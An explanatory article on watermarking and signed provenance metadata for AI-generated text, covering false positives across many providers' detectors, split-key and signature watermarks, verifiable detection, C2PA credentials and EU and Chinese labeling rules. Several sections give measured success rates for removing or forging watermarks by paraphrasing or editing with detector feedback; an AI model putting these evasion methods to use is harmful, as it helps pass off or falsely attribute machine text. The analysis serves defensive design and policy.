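| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% | 3.29 | 232 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% | 3.54 | 258 |

The amount of text needed grows slowly with the number of detectors. Going from ten detectors to fifty takes only about 22% more text, so the number of providers is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, as long as someone corrects for multiple testing.

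The editor can apply a stricter threshold herself only if the providers give her scores or let her choose the threshold. If they give only yes-or-no answers at a fixed 1% false-positive rate, she can only add tests. With a longer document, she can submit two separate passages and require the same detector to flag both. If the text is human-written and the passages share no phrases, this happens in 0.01% of cases per detector, or 0.1% across ten. But this uses the evidence inefficiently. OpenAI's published detection rate for psychology text is 80% at 200 tokens, so both halves of a marked 400-token passage would test positive about 64% of the time. One test of the whole passage detects 95%, although at the looser 1% false-positive rate.

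False positives can also add up within a single provider's detector if the provider changes its key. The Code requires a replacement detector to recognise content that the provider marked earlier, so the detector may have to test a text with every old key. A change of tokenizer can add tests too, because detection can fail with the wrong one. In Wang and Li's experiments, SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 100% with the right tokenizer to 0.6% with a wrong one. If a provider tests five keys, each with a 1% false positive rate, its total false positive rate is 4.9%. The provider has all the scores and can correct for this before it answers, and the editor can then count its detector as one test. If ten providers each have five keys and none of them corrects, she is in effect running 50 tests, and a human-written memo has a 39.5% chance of at least one false positive.

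### What this does to 1,000 essays

In the earlier example, a school collects 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 50. Suppose the school does not know which models the students used, so it checks every essay with ten detectors. Suppose also that each AI essay carries the mark of one of the ten providers, and that the right detector finds 90% of marks at a 1% false positive rate. Assuming that every AI essay is marked is generous, since many carry no mark that any of the ten detectors could read.

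| Check | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector at 1%, if all 50 came from that provider | 45 | 9 or 10 | 17% |
| Ten detectors at 1% each | 45 | 91 | 67% |
| Ten detectors at 0.1% each | 35 | 9 or 10 | 21% |
| Ten detectors at 0.1% each, essays 47% longer | 45 | 9 or 10 | 17% |

Without the correction, two out of three flagged students would be innocent, even though every provider's 1% rate is accurate. The correction makes the school miss ten more AI essays but wrongly flag about 81 fewer students. That is plainly the better choice for a school, though about one flag in five would still be false. A newsroom that treats flags only as a reason to make more phone calls might reasonably accept a looser threshold.

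### When several models worked on one text

If Anthropic's detector flags the memo and OpenAI's does not, both results can be correct. Texts produced using two models are harder to judge.

If ChatGPT drafts the memo with its watermark on and Claude then rewrites it thoroughly, Claude's watermark is at full strength, as in a translation, but OpenAI's survives only where ChatGPT's original word sequences remain. According to the Chinese newspaper article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), replacing 10% of the words in a watermarked 400-token passage with synonyms cuts OpenAI's detection rate from 92% to 66%. Replacing 25% cuts it to the 17% mentioned earlier.

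Wang and Li had three models, which added no mark of their own, fully rewrite 200-token passages carrying a SynthID-Text mark. They then measured how often a rewritten passage scored higher than a human text; guessing would give 50%. The rate was 98% for Parrot, which paraphrases sentence by sentence, 79% for an instruction-following Mistral model, and 70% for DIPPER, which paraphrases more freely. So some trace of the original mark often remains, but the Mistral and DIPPER rates are too low for reliable detection at a strict threshold. After a thorough rewrite, the editor would most likely see a positive result from Anthropic and none from OpenAI, and might wrongly conclude that Claude had written the memo from scratch.

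A light edit reverses the attribution. If Claude replaces only a tenth of the words, the expected z-score for its watermark in the green-list example is about 0.6, so Anthropic's detector would usually not detect it.

Joining passages from different models weakens each provider's mark. If one provider's model wrote a share f of the text, that provider's detector scores the rest like unmarked text, and the expected z for the whole text is f times what it would be if that model had written everything. Suppose three models each wrote 100 tokens of a 300-token text, and 65% of each model's tokens are green for its own provider's detector. Each detector's expected z is then about 1.7 for the whole text, below even the 1% threshold, compared with 3.0 for its own model's 100 tokens. All three detectors could therefore miss the text, even though AI wrote all of it.

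Wang and Li built texts of this kind by having Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OpenLLaMA take turns writing up to 100 tokens each under the same key. For two older watermarking methods, a detector using one model's tokenizer picked up the signal only in that model's segment. The signal stayed near zero in the other segments.

A detector can look for marked regions within a document, and *TextSeal* includes a way to find several. The Code allows but does not require providers to report which parts of a text AI produced and what share they make up. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's textGrain paper, told 樊 in an interview that the watermark cannot determine the shares of AI and human writing in a text. If the editor cuts the memo into sections herself and submits each one, every section adds another test that she has to correct for.

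### When two detectors both report a mark

Two positive results can both be right. The text may combine passages from two models, or one model may have rewritten another's text and left enough of the original wording to trigger the first model's detector. A company may also have added a second watermark on purpose.

Nagatsuka, Morishita and Sogawa (2025) showed in *A Nested Watermark for Large Language Models* that one text can carry two watermarks. Their software uses one key to choose a green list of tokens to favor, then uses a second key to split that list and favor part of it further. They generated answers of up to 300 tokens to 1,000 prompts with an open Llama model and set the detection threshold at z = 4. The detector found the outer mark every time, with an average z of 10.34, and missed 1.2% of the inner marks, which averaged 7.94. False positives were at most 0.1%.

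The double mark lowered quality as judged by GPT-4, which preferred the unmarked answer in 40.6% of comparisons and the marked one in 25.2%. The test for the inner mark counts only tokens that are green under the outer key, so it needs both keys, which rival providers would not share. The same software added both marks, so the experiment did not measure detection rates for two companies' marks that end up in one text by accident.

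A company that only buys access to someone else's model could also add a watermark. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2026) describes a scheme that only requires requesting text from a model and can nest watermarks using several keys. An app built on Claude could use it to add the app maker's watermark to text that already carries Anthropic's. Both companies' detectors would then correctly flag the text.

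Two detectors can also flag the same essay by chance. In the school example, with ten detectors that each have a 1% false positive rate, about four human essays would get two or more flags. About four AI essays would get a correct flag and also a false one from another provider. If no student used two models, an essay with two flags is therefore about as likely to be human as AI-written. At a 0.1% rate per detector, only about one such school in 24 would see two false flags on a human essay. Two flags are therefore good evidence of AI involvement at the 0.1% rate, but weak evidence at 1%.

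### Sending a confidential text to ten companies

Someone who wants to use ten providers' detectors has to apply to each provider, accept its terms and wait for approval. A school checking 1,000 essays against all ten would have to make 10,000 submissions. The Code does not allow providers to limit the number of requests from media, fact-checkers, educational institutions and several other expert groups, but it encourages them to use rate limits against attacks on their watermarks. A provider could do both by slowing requests down without capping the total, though the delay could still keep a school from checking every essay before grades are due. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge users outside these groups for large volumes of requests if the detector is expensive to run.

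Disclosure may matter more to the editor than delay. The memo could expose her source, and it might be about one of the ten companies. She can limit disclosure by starting with the most likely provider and stopping at the first positive result. But this mostly helps if the memo is AI-written. About 91% of the time, a human-written memo gets no positive result from the first nine detectors, so it goes to all ten companies.

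The Code requires providers to treat submitted text as privacy-sensitive and keep it confidential in transit and in storage. They may use it only for detection, with limited exceptions such as preventing abuse, making sure the detector works, and feedback the user has agreed to. They must delete the text immediately after the check and may not keep a verbatim copy. For security, they may keep minimal data such as traffic logs for a limited time.

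These rules address the fear that a provider might train its models on submitted documents. But they bind only signatories, and the editor cannot confirm that the ten companies deleted her memo. The logs may also show that her newspaper ran a check on a particular day, which could itself be sensitive if the memo came from inside one of the companies.

The Code encourages providers to accept, where feasible, a derivative of the text that does not reveal its meaning. This is difficult with these watermarks because the detector can recompute the scores only from the exact sequence of tokens. The editor can protect some details by replacing names before she submits the memo. Even if each one-token replacement spoils the evidence from five tokens, ten replacements in a 400-token memo would lower the expected z in the green-list example from 6.0 to about 5.3, which is still a clear signal.

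Puccetti proposes a central verifier that would accept a text once and pass it to every participating provider's detector. This would save the editor nine submissions, but the memo would still reach all ten companies, and the false positives would still add up unless the verifier corrected for them. The Code also allows a provider to distribute its detector as software that runs on the user's computer. The memo would then stay in the newsroom, but with the watermarks now in use, the software would have to contain the provider's secret key.

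## Could the detectors be made public?

If the newspaper editor could download every provider's detector, she could check her memo without showing it to anyone, and the accused student could repeat the school's test. Providers refuse because they expect open detectors to help people remove or forge watermarks. Removing a watermark means changing the text until the detector no longer finds it, and forging one means putting a provider's watermark in text its model did not write.

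The risk depends on how much a provider opens up:

- With a public query service, anyone can submit text and get an answer, up to a limit on the number of queries. The key stays on the provider's servers.
- With a published detector, anyone can run the test on their own computer, but the software does not contain the key for adding the watermark.
- With a fully published key, anyone can test for the watermark and anyone can add it.

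Any provider could open a query service now, as OpenAI and Google have done for images. Publishing the detector itself is impossible with SynthID-Text, textGrain or a green list, because their detectors have to contain the same key that adds the watermark.

### The case for secrecy

Someone trying to remove a watermark can use a public detector to check their edits and stop as soon as the watermark is gone. They damage the text less than if they had to guess how much to change. If the detector gives scores, they can also see which changes work. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) treats this as a conceptual problem with watermarks in general, since letting third parties detect a mark gives them information that helps them remove or fake it.

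Removing a watermark lets a student or spammer escape a filter. Forging one can do more damage, because it falsely attributes text to a provider. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a name inserted into a defamatory sentence and fabricated evidence that a company complied with the law. A provider would find it hard to disown such text if its own detector flagged it.

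These harms justify secrecy only if a public detector makes the attacks much easier than they already are. Anyone can try to remove a watermark by asking a second model to rephrase the text. An attacker can also forge a marked text without a detector, either by changing a few words of a genuine one so that its meaning changes or by learning the watermark's pattern from a large collection of outputs. Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland write that researchers had assumed a public detector adds danger but had not measured how much.

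They had an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 1,000 questions. They then tried to remove the watermark from its answers, which averaged 360 tokens. For forgery, they started from 1,000 human answers averaging 220 tokens. The detector had a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often attacks fooled the detector when the attacker had no access to it, when it answered only yes or no, and when it gave a score for every token.

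| Attack | Watermark | No access | Yes or no | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Aaronson's scheme | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| | Green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by changing up to 10% of the words | Aaronson's scheme | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| | Green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Aaronson's scheme | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
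| Forgery by changing up to 10% of the words | Aaronson's scheme | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| | Green list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Keeping a detector secret does little to stop people who are willing to have the whole text rewritten, since they usually evade detection without access to it. Secrecy matters more against people who want to keep most of the wording, and most against forgers. These risks rule out publishing the key of an ordinary watermark. Returning a p-value (the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high) is nearly as risky as returning token scores, because an attacker can compare the p-values of almost identical texts. This takes more queries than using token scores, so a rate limit would help.

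Yes-or-no answers are much safer, at least against the attacks in this experiment, which used the answer only to decide when to stop. A more patient attacker might do better. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for verifiable detection, notes that a detector reporting only on whole texts can still reveal information about single words if a user can compare its answers for nearly identical texts. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector also wrongly flags about one unmarked text in a thousand, so unlimited queries would eventually produce a false attribution. A provider could make probing harder by adding random answers near the threshold, but Milis and colleagues did not test this.

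The evidence therefore supports keeping the key and the scores from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a rate-limited public service that answers yes or no.

Such a service would not fully meet the needs of the editor, who wanted a stricter threshold because she was combining ten detectors. If she could choose the threshold freely, she could find the score by trying several, and so could an attacker. A provider could instead offer a single strict threshold for people who check many detectors.

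### Splitting the key in two

Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the watermark. The idea goes back to a 1997 video watermark by Frank Hartung and Bernd Girod, who published part of a key so that anyone could detect the mark. In the text version, the provider creates two independent keys, one public and one private. For each token, the sampler picks one of the keys with equal probability, then uses it to choose the token as Aaronson's scheme does. *TextSeal* already uses two keys in this way to make answers more varied.

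Nobody can tell afterwards which key the sampler used for each token, so the detectors score every token under each key they hold. As in textGrain, the score is −log(1 − u), where u is the number the key assigns to the token. Adding the scores gives one total for the public key, S_pub, and one for the private key, S_priv.

The public detector uses only S_pub, and all it can decide is whether the public half of the watermark is present. The provider's private detector has both totals and runs two tests:

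1. It adds S_pub and S_priv to decide whether the text carries the watermark. This is more sensitive than the public test.
2. It calculates the difference, T = S_pub − S_priv, to look for tampering. If the first test found a watermark, an unusually high T suggests forgery. If it found none, an unusually low T suggests removal.

In untampered text, T should be near zero whether or not the text has a watermark, because the sampler was equally likely to use either key. Someone who edits a text using the public detector changes S_pub much more than S_priv. To judge whether T is too large, the software recalculates the difference 50,000 times, each time swapping the two scores at randomly chosen tokens. It reports tampering if fewer than about one in a thousand of these results are as extreme as the real one.

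In one example, the researchers forged a watermark onto a human answer about flat taxes. Both the public detector and the combined test found a watermark. But the difference between the totals had a p-value of 0.00024, so the private detector correctly reported a forgery. A human answer about the video game No Man's Sky, with about 5% of its words changed, passed all the tests.

The second test raises the false-alarm rate on unmarked text from 0.1% to about 0.2%, because either test can give a false alarm. The private detector also wrongly classified 0.17% of 5,992 genuine marked texts as forgeries.

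### What the split costs in detection

Each key marks only about half the tokens, so the expected z-score from the public key is half of what a single-key watermark would give. Adding the two keys' scores gives about 71% (1/√2) of the single-key z-score, because the sum includes the random variation of both.

For a 400-token memo in the earlier green-list example, the expected z is 6.0 with a single key, about 4.2 for the private detector and 3.0 for the public one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the single-key detector would catch nearly every memo, the private detector about 87% and the public detector about 46%. The private detector needs twice as much text to match the single-key detector, and the public detector needs four times as much.

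The measured gap between the two detectors fits this. On the full answers, the public detector caught 91.0% of untouched marked texts and the private detector caught 98.3%. On only the first 100 tokens, the public detector caught 24.6% and the private one 57.7%. These rates also depend heavily on the model. For Gemma 3 4B, which has less varied word choice, the rates for 100 tokens were 1.6% and 6.4% at an ordinary randomness setting. A public detector of this kind would be nearly useless for a short paragraph from such a model.

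### How well the split withstands attack

In the next experiments, attackers received token scores from the public detector but did not know the private key. The last column shows how many attacks fooled both of the provider's tests.

| Attack | Fooled public detector | Fooled combined test | Fooled both private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery, up to 10% of words changed | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
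| Forgery, up to 20% of words changed | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Forgery, up to 40% of words changed | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Removal, up to 10% of words changed | 99.8% | 79.3% | 32.4% |
| Removal, up to 20% of words changed | 99.9% | 99.2% | 2.9% |
| Removal, 20% of words changed without any detector | 62.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Removal by rephrasing without any detector | 92.3% | 82.0% | 81.7% |

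The split works well against careless attackers, because pushing the public score harder makes the tampering more obvious. It works less well against attackers who know about the second test and push the score less. In the worst case, 44.7% of their forgeries fooled both private tests. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes the forgery that a public detector enables as "mostly detectable", which is only just true in that case.

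A yes-or-no service built on the public key does better. Attackers who could change up to 20% of the words and stopped when the public detector no longer found a watermark fooled the provider 4.3% of the time. Attackers without any detector, who changed the full 20%, succeeded 25.6% of the time. The first group did worse because they stopped while the private detector could still find the watermark. If they made twice as many edits as the public detector required, within the same 20% limit, their success rate rose to 15.6%.

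Milis and colleagues also built split versions of the green list and SynthID-Text, and the private tests again caught many of the attacks. They did not test textGrain, which OpenAI had released only days earlier. A provider adopting the split would have to change how its models mark new text, and the public key would not work on text they had already generated.

The split protects the provider better than it protects the public. A newspaper that uses the public detector cannot run the tampering test, so a good forgery would fool the newspaper until the provider announced that the text was forged. Nobody outside the provider could check that announcement, because the evidence for it would depend on the private key.

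### Watermarks based on digital signatures

With a digital signature, a provider would mark text using a secret key, and anyone could check the mark with the matching public key but not create one. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues proposed a text watermark of this kind in 2023. The model writes an opening block of text, and the provider's software signs a hash of it. The software then hides the signature in the words that follow by generating them repeatedly until they encode the right bits. A reader's software extracts the signature and uses the public key to check it against the opening block.

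Forging a signature on a new block is practically impossible without the secret key. However, correcting a single typo in the opening block changes its hash and invalidates the signature. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) identifies this weakness in both its own unforgeable scheme and the one by Fairoze and colleagues, and calls for signatures that survive small changes.

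A signature also needs a long text to hold it. Luan and colleagues, who developed a competing watermark, tested a signature scheme that needs about 1,000 tokens. It detected 97.4% of marked texts of that length, but the quality of the text was much worse. A small Qwen model solved 81.1% of a set of school maths problems without the watermark and 1.4% with it. On a set of programming tasks, its score fell from 54.9% to zero. A larger model or different settings might give better results, but no provider could accept losses near this size.

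*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) solves the editing problem in theory. It replaces the ordinary hash with one that still lets software tell whether two texts differ in only a few places. It also narrows the definition of forgery to texts that pass detection although they are far from everything the model wrote. The usual definition includes any altered text that passes, which rules out tolerating edits. The paper proves that a watermark can then survive small changes, resist forgery and remain undetectable to anyone without a key.

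Their method can also recover the original wording of an edited passage, so a teacher could see which sentences the AI wrote and how the student changed them. But the guarantee covers only substitutions, and editors also insert and delete words. Eight months later, Milis and colleagues still knew of no cryptographic watermark that was robust, fast and publicly verifiable.

Another approach is to train two neural networks, one to add the watermark and one to detect it, and publish only the detector. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) objects that an attacker can use the published network to train another one that removes the watermark. The method also lacks a threshold tied to a stated error rate. In tests by Luan and colleagues, its detector flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts at the default setting.

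### Robust or hard to forge

In his study for the European Commission, Puccetti finds that current methods can be robust or hard to forge, but none is both. A robust watermark survives small edits, even those that reverse the meaning of a text. If a chatbot writes that a medicine is safe for children and someone inserts "not", the watermark will almost certainly survive, and the provider's detector will attribute the altered statement to its model. A mark that is hard to forge, such as a digital signature, becomes invalid after the same edit, so anyone can remove it. Puccetti adds that combining a watermark with signed metadata does not solve this, because a forger can strip the metadata and then alter the marked text.

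This trade-off also applies to split keys. When Milis and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in marked texts without using a detector, the private detector still found the watermark in 93.3% of them. The tampering test is little help against such edits, because they weaken both halves of the watermark equally and leave T near zero. These replacements were not meant to change the meaning, and a forger who wanted to change it would often need far fewer. The split can expose someone who used the public detector to build up a false watermark, but not someone who edited text that carried a real one.

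Lin and colleagues propose recovering the original wording, which is a better defense against this kind of forgery. The mark survives the edit, but the reader can see that the model never wrote "not". A provider could do something similar today by storing everything its models write and comparing a disputed text with its records. Puccetti points out that this would reduce users' privacy, since they could no longer insist that the provider keep no copy of their conversations.

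### Checking a detector that stays secret

If a detector is secret, outsiders have to trust its error rates and its verdicts. Duan and colleagues describe a provider that uses a watermark as evidence in court. If the provider reveals the key, someone may use it to attack the watermark, but if it refuses, the court has only its word that it ran the test properly. A student accused of cheating on the basis of a secret detector can't check the result either.

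Stated error rates need checking. Luan and colleagues ran several detectors on a million unmarked texts. At a setting that should have produced 10 false positives, one version of the green-list watermark produced 10, but another, SelfHash, produced 136. A provider that relied on SelfHash's theoretical error rate would have understated the risk to innocent people by a factor of nearly 14.

Outsiders could measure such errors through a query service, without the key. But to estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% to within about 20%, they would have to see around 25 false positives, which takes about 25,000 human-written texts. At 100 queries a day, that would take more than eight months. Query limits strict enough to slow attackers would also slow auditors, so providers would have to give independent auditors a higher allowance.

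Even a good audit would not show that the provider ran the same detector on a particular student's essay. To show that, the provider would need to supply a proof with each result. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Researchers proposed such proofs for watermark detection in the early 2000s, and Duan and colleagues have implemented them for three text watermarks, including a version of SynthID-Text. Their software splits detection into simple steps, such as hashing, comparing and adding, and proves that the provider carried out each one correctly. It requires changes to how the watermark generates its random numbers, so a provider could not simply apply it to text it has already marked. The text is also a public input to the proof, which makes the method unsuitable for the editor's confidential memo.

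VOW, the system by Luan and colleagues, keeps the text private as well. It uses a modified green-list watermark and works as follows:

1. Before using the watermark, the provider publishes a signed record. It contains a public key that commits the provider to one secret key, along with the exact test and threshold.
2. The user's software splits the text into short overlapping sequences of tokens, disguises each one mathematically and sends them to the provider.
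3. The provider applies its secret key to the disguised sequences and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key it committed to.
4. The user's software checks the proof, removes the disguise, counts the green tokens and calculates the result itself.

The provider learns roughly how long the text is but not its contents. It can refuse to answer, but it cannot pass off a false result as correct. The user can later give the text and the saved exchange to a third party, who can recheck the result without the provider's help. If a school used VOW, the student could confirm that the score was calculated correctly, which a signed result under the Code does not prove.

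In tests with the threshold set for 10 false positives per million texts, VOW produced 6, and it detected 93.6% of marked 100-token texts and 99.4% of 200-token ones. Checking 500 tokens took about 0.06 seconds, excluding network delays. The watermark reduced the small Qwen model's score from 81.1% to 78.0% on the maths problems and from 54.9% to 50.0% on the programming tasks. Paraphrasing substantially weakened the watermark, as it did every other one in the comparison.

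VOW's main drawback is that the user learns whether each token is green. Luan and colleagues showed that a forger could use this information to assemble a text that passes an honest check, although the provider's model never wrote it. Rate limits would help, because a forger needs many rounds of queries while an honest user can send the whole text in one batch. But the queries are disguised, so the provider cannot inspect them to see what a user is doing. This makes VOW better suited to approved auditors than to an anonymous public service.

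A proof also cannot show that a provider marks all the text it claims to mark, or that nobody else has its key. To check the marking, auditors would have to collect samples from the provider's products and test them. Checking whether the key has leaked is harder, because text that someone else marks with it would pass the same test as the provider's own.

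## What C2PA can and cannot do for text

A file containing text can carry a mark that anyone can check without the provider's secret key. The main standard for such marks comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes the coalition as a non-profit standards body under the Linux Foundation. Software that follows the standard attaches signed metadata, called Content Credentials, which records where a file came from and what has changed it. The metadata is separate from the words, which makes it easy to verify but also easy to lose.

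### How anyone can check a signed file

The technical name for a credential is a manifest. Under the specification that C2PA (2026) published in January, a program creates one in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions. One might record that an AI model generated the content, and another might name the software.
2. It computes a hash of the file, so that any later change will show, and adds it as a further assertion. The program leaves out the bytes that hold the manifest, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself.
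3. It lists the assertions in a record called a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It attaches the signer's certificate, which contains the matching public key, and puts the finished manifest into the file.

To check the file, a reader's software recomputes the hash and uses the public key to verify the signature. It then checks the chain of signatures behind the certificate. A certificate authority has signed the certificate, a higher authority may have signed that authority's own certificate, and the chain should end at an authority on C2PA's trust list. Browsers check websites' identities in much the same way. The official list dates from January 2024 (C2PA, 2025), and a conformance programme now manages it.

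Anyone can make a certificate in OpenAI's name and sign a false manifest with it. The signature would be valid, but the certificate would not chain to the trust list, so validation software would not report the manifest as trusted.

As with signature-based watermarks, the public key can verify signatures but cannot create them, so publishing it does not help forgers. The text watermarks that providers now use lack this property. A common type of signature is only 64 bytes, which fits far more easily into a file than into a choice of words.

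If the newspaper editor received her memo as a signed PDF, she could check it much more easily than pasted text. The credential names its signer, so she would need one check instead of ten. The check has no detection threshold and no false positives to add up, and it works as well for a single sentence as for a long report. She could also run it on her own computer without showing the memo to any company.

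However, a valid credential only shows who signed the file and that its content has not changed since. The signer's statements could still be wrong. Since 2024, C2PA's trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, not for people, so a credential from a chatbot does not identify an author. If a historian writes an article herself and asks a chatbot to turn it into a PDF, the credential may name the chatbot. If a student pastes a chatbot's essay into a blank document and saves it, the new file normally has no record of the chatbot.

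### One report, from export to email

Suppose an analyst in Brussels has ChatGPT write a 1,200-word market report and exports it as a PDF. The PDF has OpenAI's credential and, because she is in the EU, the text also has OpenAI's watermark. The table shows what happens to each mark as the report passes from person to person.

| Step | Content Credential | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Export from ChatGPT as a PDF | Valid | Present |
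| Opening, renaming or attaching the file to an email | Still valid, because the bytes are the same | Present |
| Correcting a figure in a program that supports C2PA | The program keeps the old manifest and adds a new one for the edit | Present |
| Correcting a figure in a program that ignores the manifest but leaves it in the file | Broken, because the hash no longer matches | Present |
| Re-saving in a program that discards the manifest | Gone | Present |
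| Copying the text into the body of an email | Gone | Present |

Re-saving is the least predictable step, because whether the metadata survives depends on the program. Anthropic lists re-saving, format conversion and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its metadata. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) says metadata can also disappear when people upload and download files.

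A broken credential shows that the file once had a manifest and that something changed afterwards, but not what changed. Correcting a typo and reversing the report's conclusion produce the same error. If the credential is missing, readers get no warning, because the file looks like any PDF that never had one.

When the analyst's colleague copies the report's text into an email, the credential stays in the PDF. The watermark survives, but the client who receives the email cannot test for it without access to OpenAI's text detector. If the colleague attached the original PDF instead, the client could verify the credential in seconds.

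### Which text formats can carry a manifest

C2PA has gradually extended its standard from images to most kinds of text file. The current version is 2.4.

| Type of text | Where the manifest goes | Supported since |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | Inside the file | April 2023 or earlier |
| Word, OpenDocument and EPUB files | Inside the ZIP package that makes up the file | Version 1.4 (November 2023) |
| Unstructured text, such as a .txt file | In invisible characters at the end | Version 2.3 (December 2025) |
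| HTML | In the page's header, or at an address that the header links to | Version 2.4 |
| Source code, Markdown and XML | In a visible block inside a comment or at the top of the file | Version 2.4 |

C2PA also allows software to store a manifest outside the file, in an online repository. Its implementation guidance recommends this for formats that cannot hold a manifest.

Unstructured text is the hardest case because it contains only characters. C2PA uses Unicode variation selectors, invisible characters that normally follow a visible character and specify which form of it to display. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can encode any manifest as a string of invisible characters and append it to the text.

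The invisible part can easily be longer than the visible text. An example in the C2PA specification sets aside 4,213 bytes for a manifest. The editor's 300-word memo has roughly 1,800 visible characters, so a manifest of that size would add more than twice as many invisible ones. A web form with a character limit might reject the memo or cut off the manifest.

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the characters as persisting through copy and paste. That is right if someone copies the whole text and the receiving program keeps every character. It often fails in ordinary use:

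- If a reader copies only the opening paragraph, the manifest stays behind, because it is at the end.
- If she copies only the last paragraph, the manifest may come along, but its hash covers the whole text and no longer matches.
- If she pastes the whole memo below a greeting, the hash does not match the email as a whole. Someone would have to separate out the original text exactly, including its invisible ending, to verify it.
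- If a newsletter combines two signed articles, the text contains two manifests, which Encypher's software reports as an error.

Anyone can easily remove the manifest on purpose, either by running a program that deletes invisible characters or by retyping the text. Neither method changes the visible text. A statistical watermark survives both because it is a pattern in the words themselves.

People who work on Unicode have also objected to the method. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains Unicode that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the standard does not permit. The standard specifies which characters a variation selector may follow and for what purpose. Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several earlier schemes for putting invisible information in text, partly because they can interfere with searching and display. Constable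 and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems. The practical risk is that software developers may treat a long run of stray selectors as an error and delete it.

So far, specialists have written most of the implementations. Encypher, which wrote C2PA's text specification and sells related services, maintains free code in four programming languages for all three newer text methods. A separate library, *c2pa-structured-text*, handles the visible comment blocks. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on their statistical watermarks for text outside files.

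### What providers attach today

Anthropic lists PNG, JPG and SVG images as examples of files that get Content Credentials, but not PDF or Word documents. OpenAI's checker supports PDFs, which makes it more useful for reports and essays. Adobe announced in *Generative AI content transparency* that it would add C2PA metadata to AI-generated text, as well as images, audio and video, across several of its product lines from August 2026.

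Microsoft uses three layers in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Office: watermarks, Content Credentials and a separate provenance marker (Microsoft, 2026). These record that an AI feature in the application created or altered the text, in addition to any mark from the underlying model. This could help with text that a user generates inside a Word document, which would have no file-level credential from a chatbot.

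Mistral announced its own marks in early December. *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company combines a statistical watermark with signed metadata where the file format allows it. Marking is on by default in Mistral's Vibe app but off for developers who use its API or Studio platform. Mistral also has a public verification page.

These companies all use an open standard, but their own checking tools can be narrow. Anthropic's file checker looks for a credential that points to Claude, and OpenAI's looks for signals from OpenAI's tools. If the fact-checker in Warsaw gives Anthropic's checker an image from ChatGPT, the checker will not find a Claude credential, though the image may have a valid credential from OpenAI. She should use a general C2PA viewer, which can show who signed the file.

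Unlike detecting a watermark, reading C2PA credentials requires no secret key, so Anthropic's file checker could report OpenAI's credentials if Anthropic added that feature. Anthropic notes that any C2PA-aware tool can read the credentials it attaches.

### Two marks in a file, one in pasted text

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has separate rules for containerised text, its term for text in a format with its own structure, such as a PDF, Word document or HTML file. Signatories must mark this text with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated and, where the time is available to the system, include a timestamp. The Code encourages providers to add the names of the company and the AI system.

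Under the Code, a watermark alone is enough for free-form text, on the assumption that plain text cannot carry metadata. C2PA's invisible characters can carry it, so the assumption is not strictly true, but it is reasonable because those characters are easily lost. Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft to argue that Article 50 should not apply to plain text at all. The final Code still requires a watermark in all but very short free-form text.

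The boundary is awkward for web pages. The Code's glossary classes HTML files as containerised text, but text on a website or in a chat as free-form text. A provider would apparently need to sign an HTML file that its model produces for download, but only watermark a chatbot's answer shown in a browser, even though the browser also uses HTML to display that answer.

The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, concludes that no other technology meets its criteria for signed metadata. Metadata is also the only marking technique for which the Code recognises existing interoperability standards, so signatories had to adopt such a standard from the start. They have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

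Signatories must also try to preserve existing metadata. If the analyst uploads her signed PDF to Claude and asks for a new version, Anthropic should keep OpenAI's metadata as far as technically feasible. Providers must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, but models under open-source licences only need to come with a notice about good practice. If the maker of an ordinary PDF editor has not signed the Code, these rules do not bind it. The Code only encourages signatories that run online platforms to preserve metadata, so the credential can still be lost where people exchange files most often.

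### China's metadata labels

China introduced metadata labels almost a year before the EU's rules took effect. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, require both visible labels for people and hidden labels for software. In text, the visible label can be a notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point between. The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, where it marks the content as AI-generated, identifies the provider that produced it and gives a reference number. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

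A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, defines the label as a short structured entry named "AIGC" in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the label and warn their audience if they find it. If it is missing, a platform must still add a warning when the uploader declares the content AI-generated or the platform's own checks suggest that it is.

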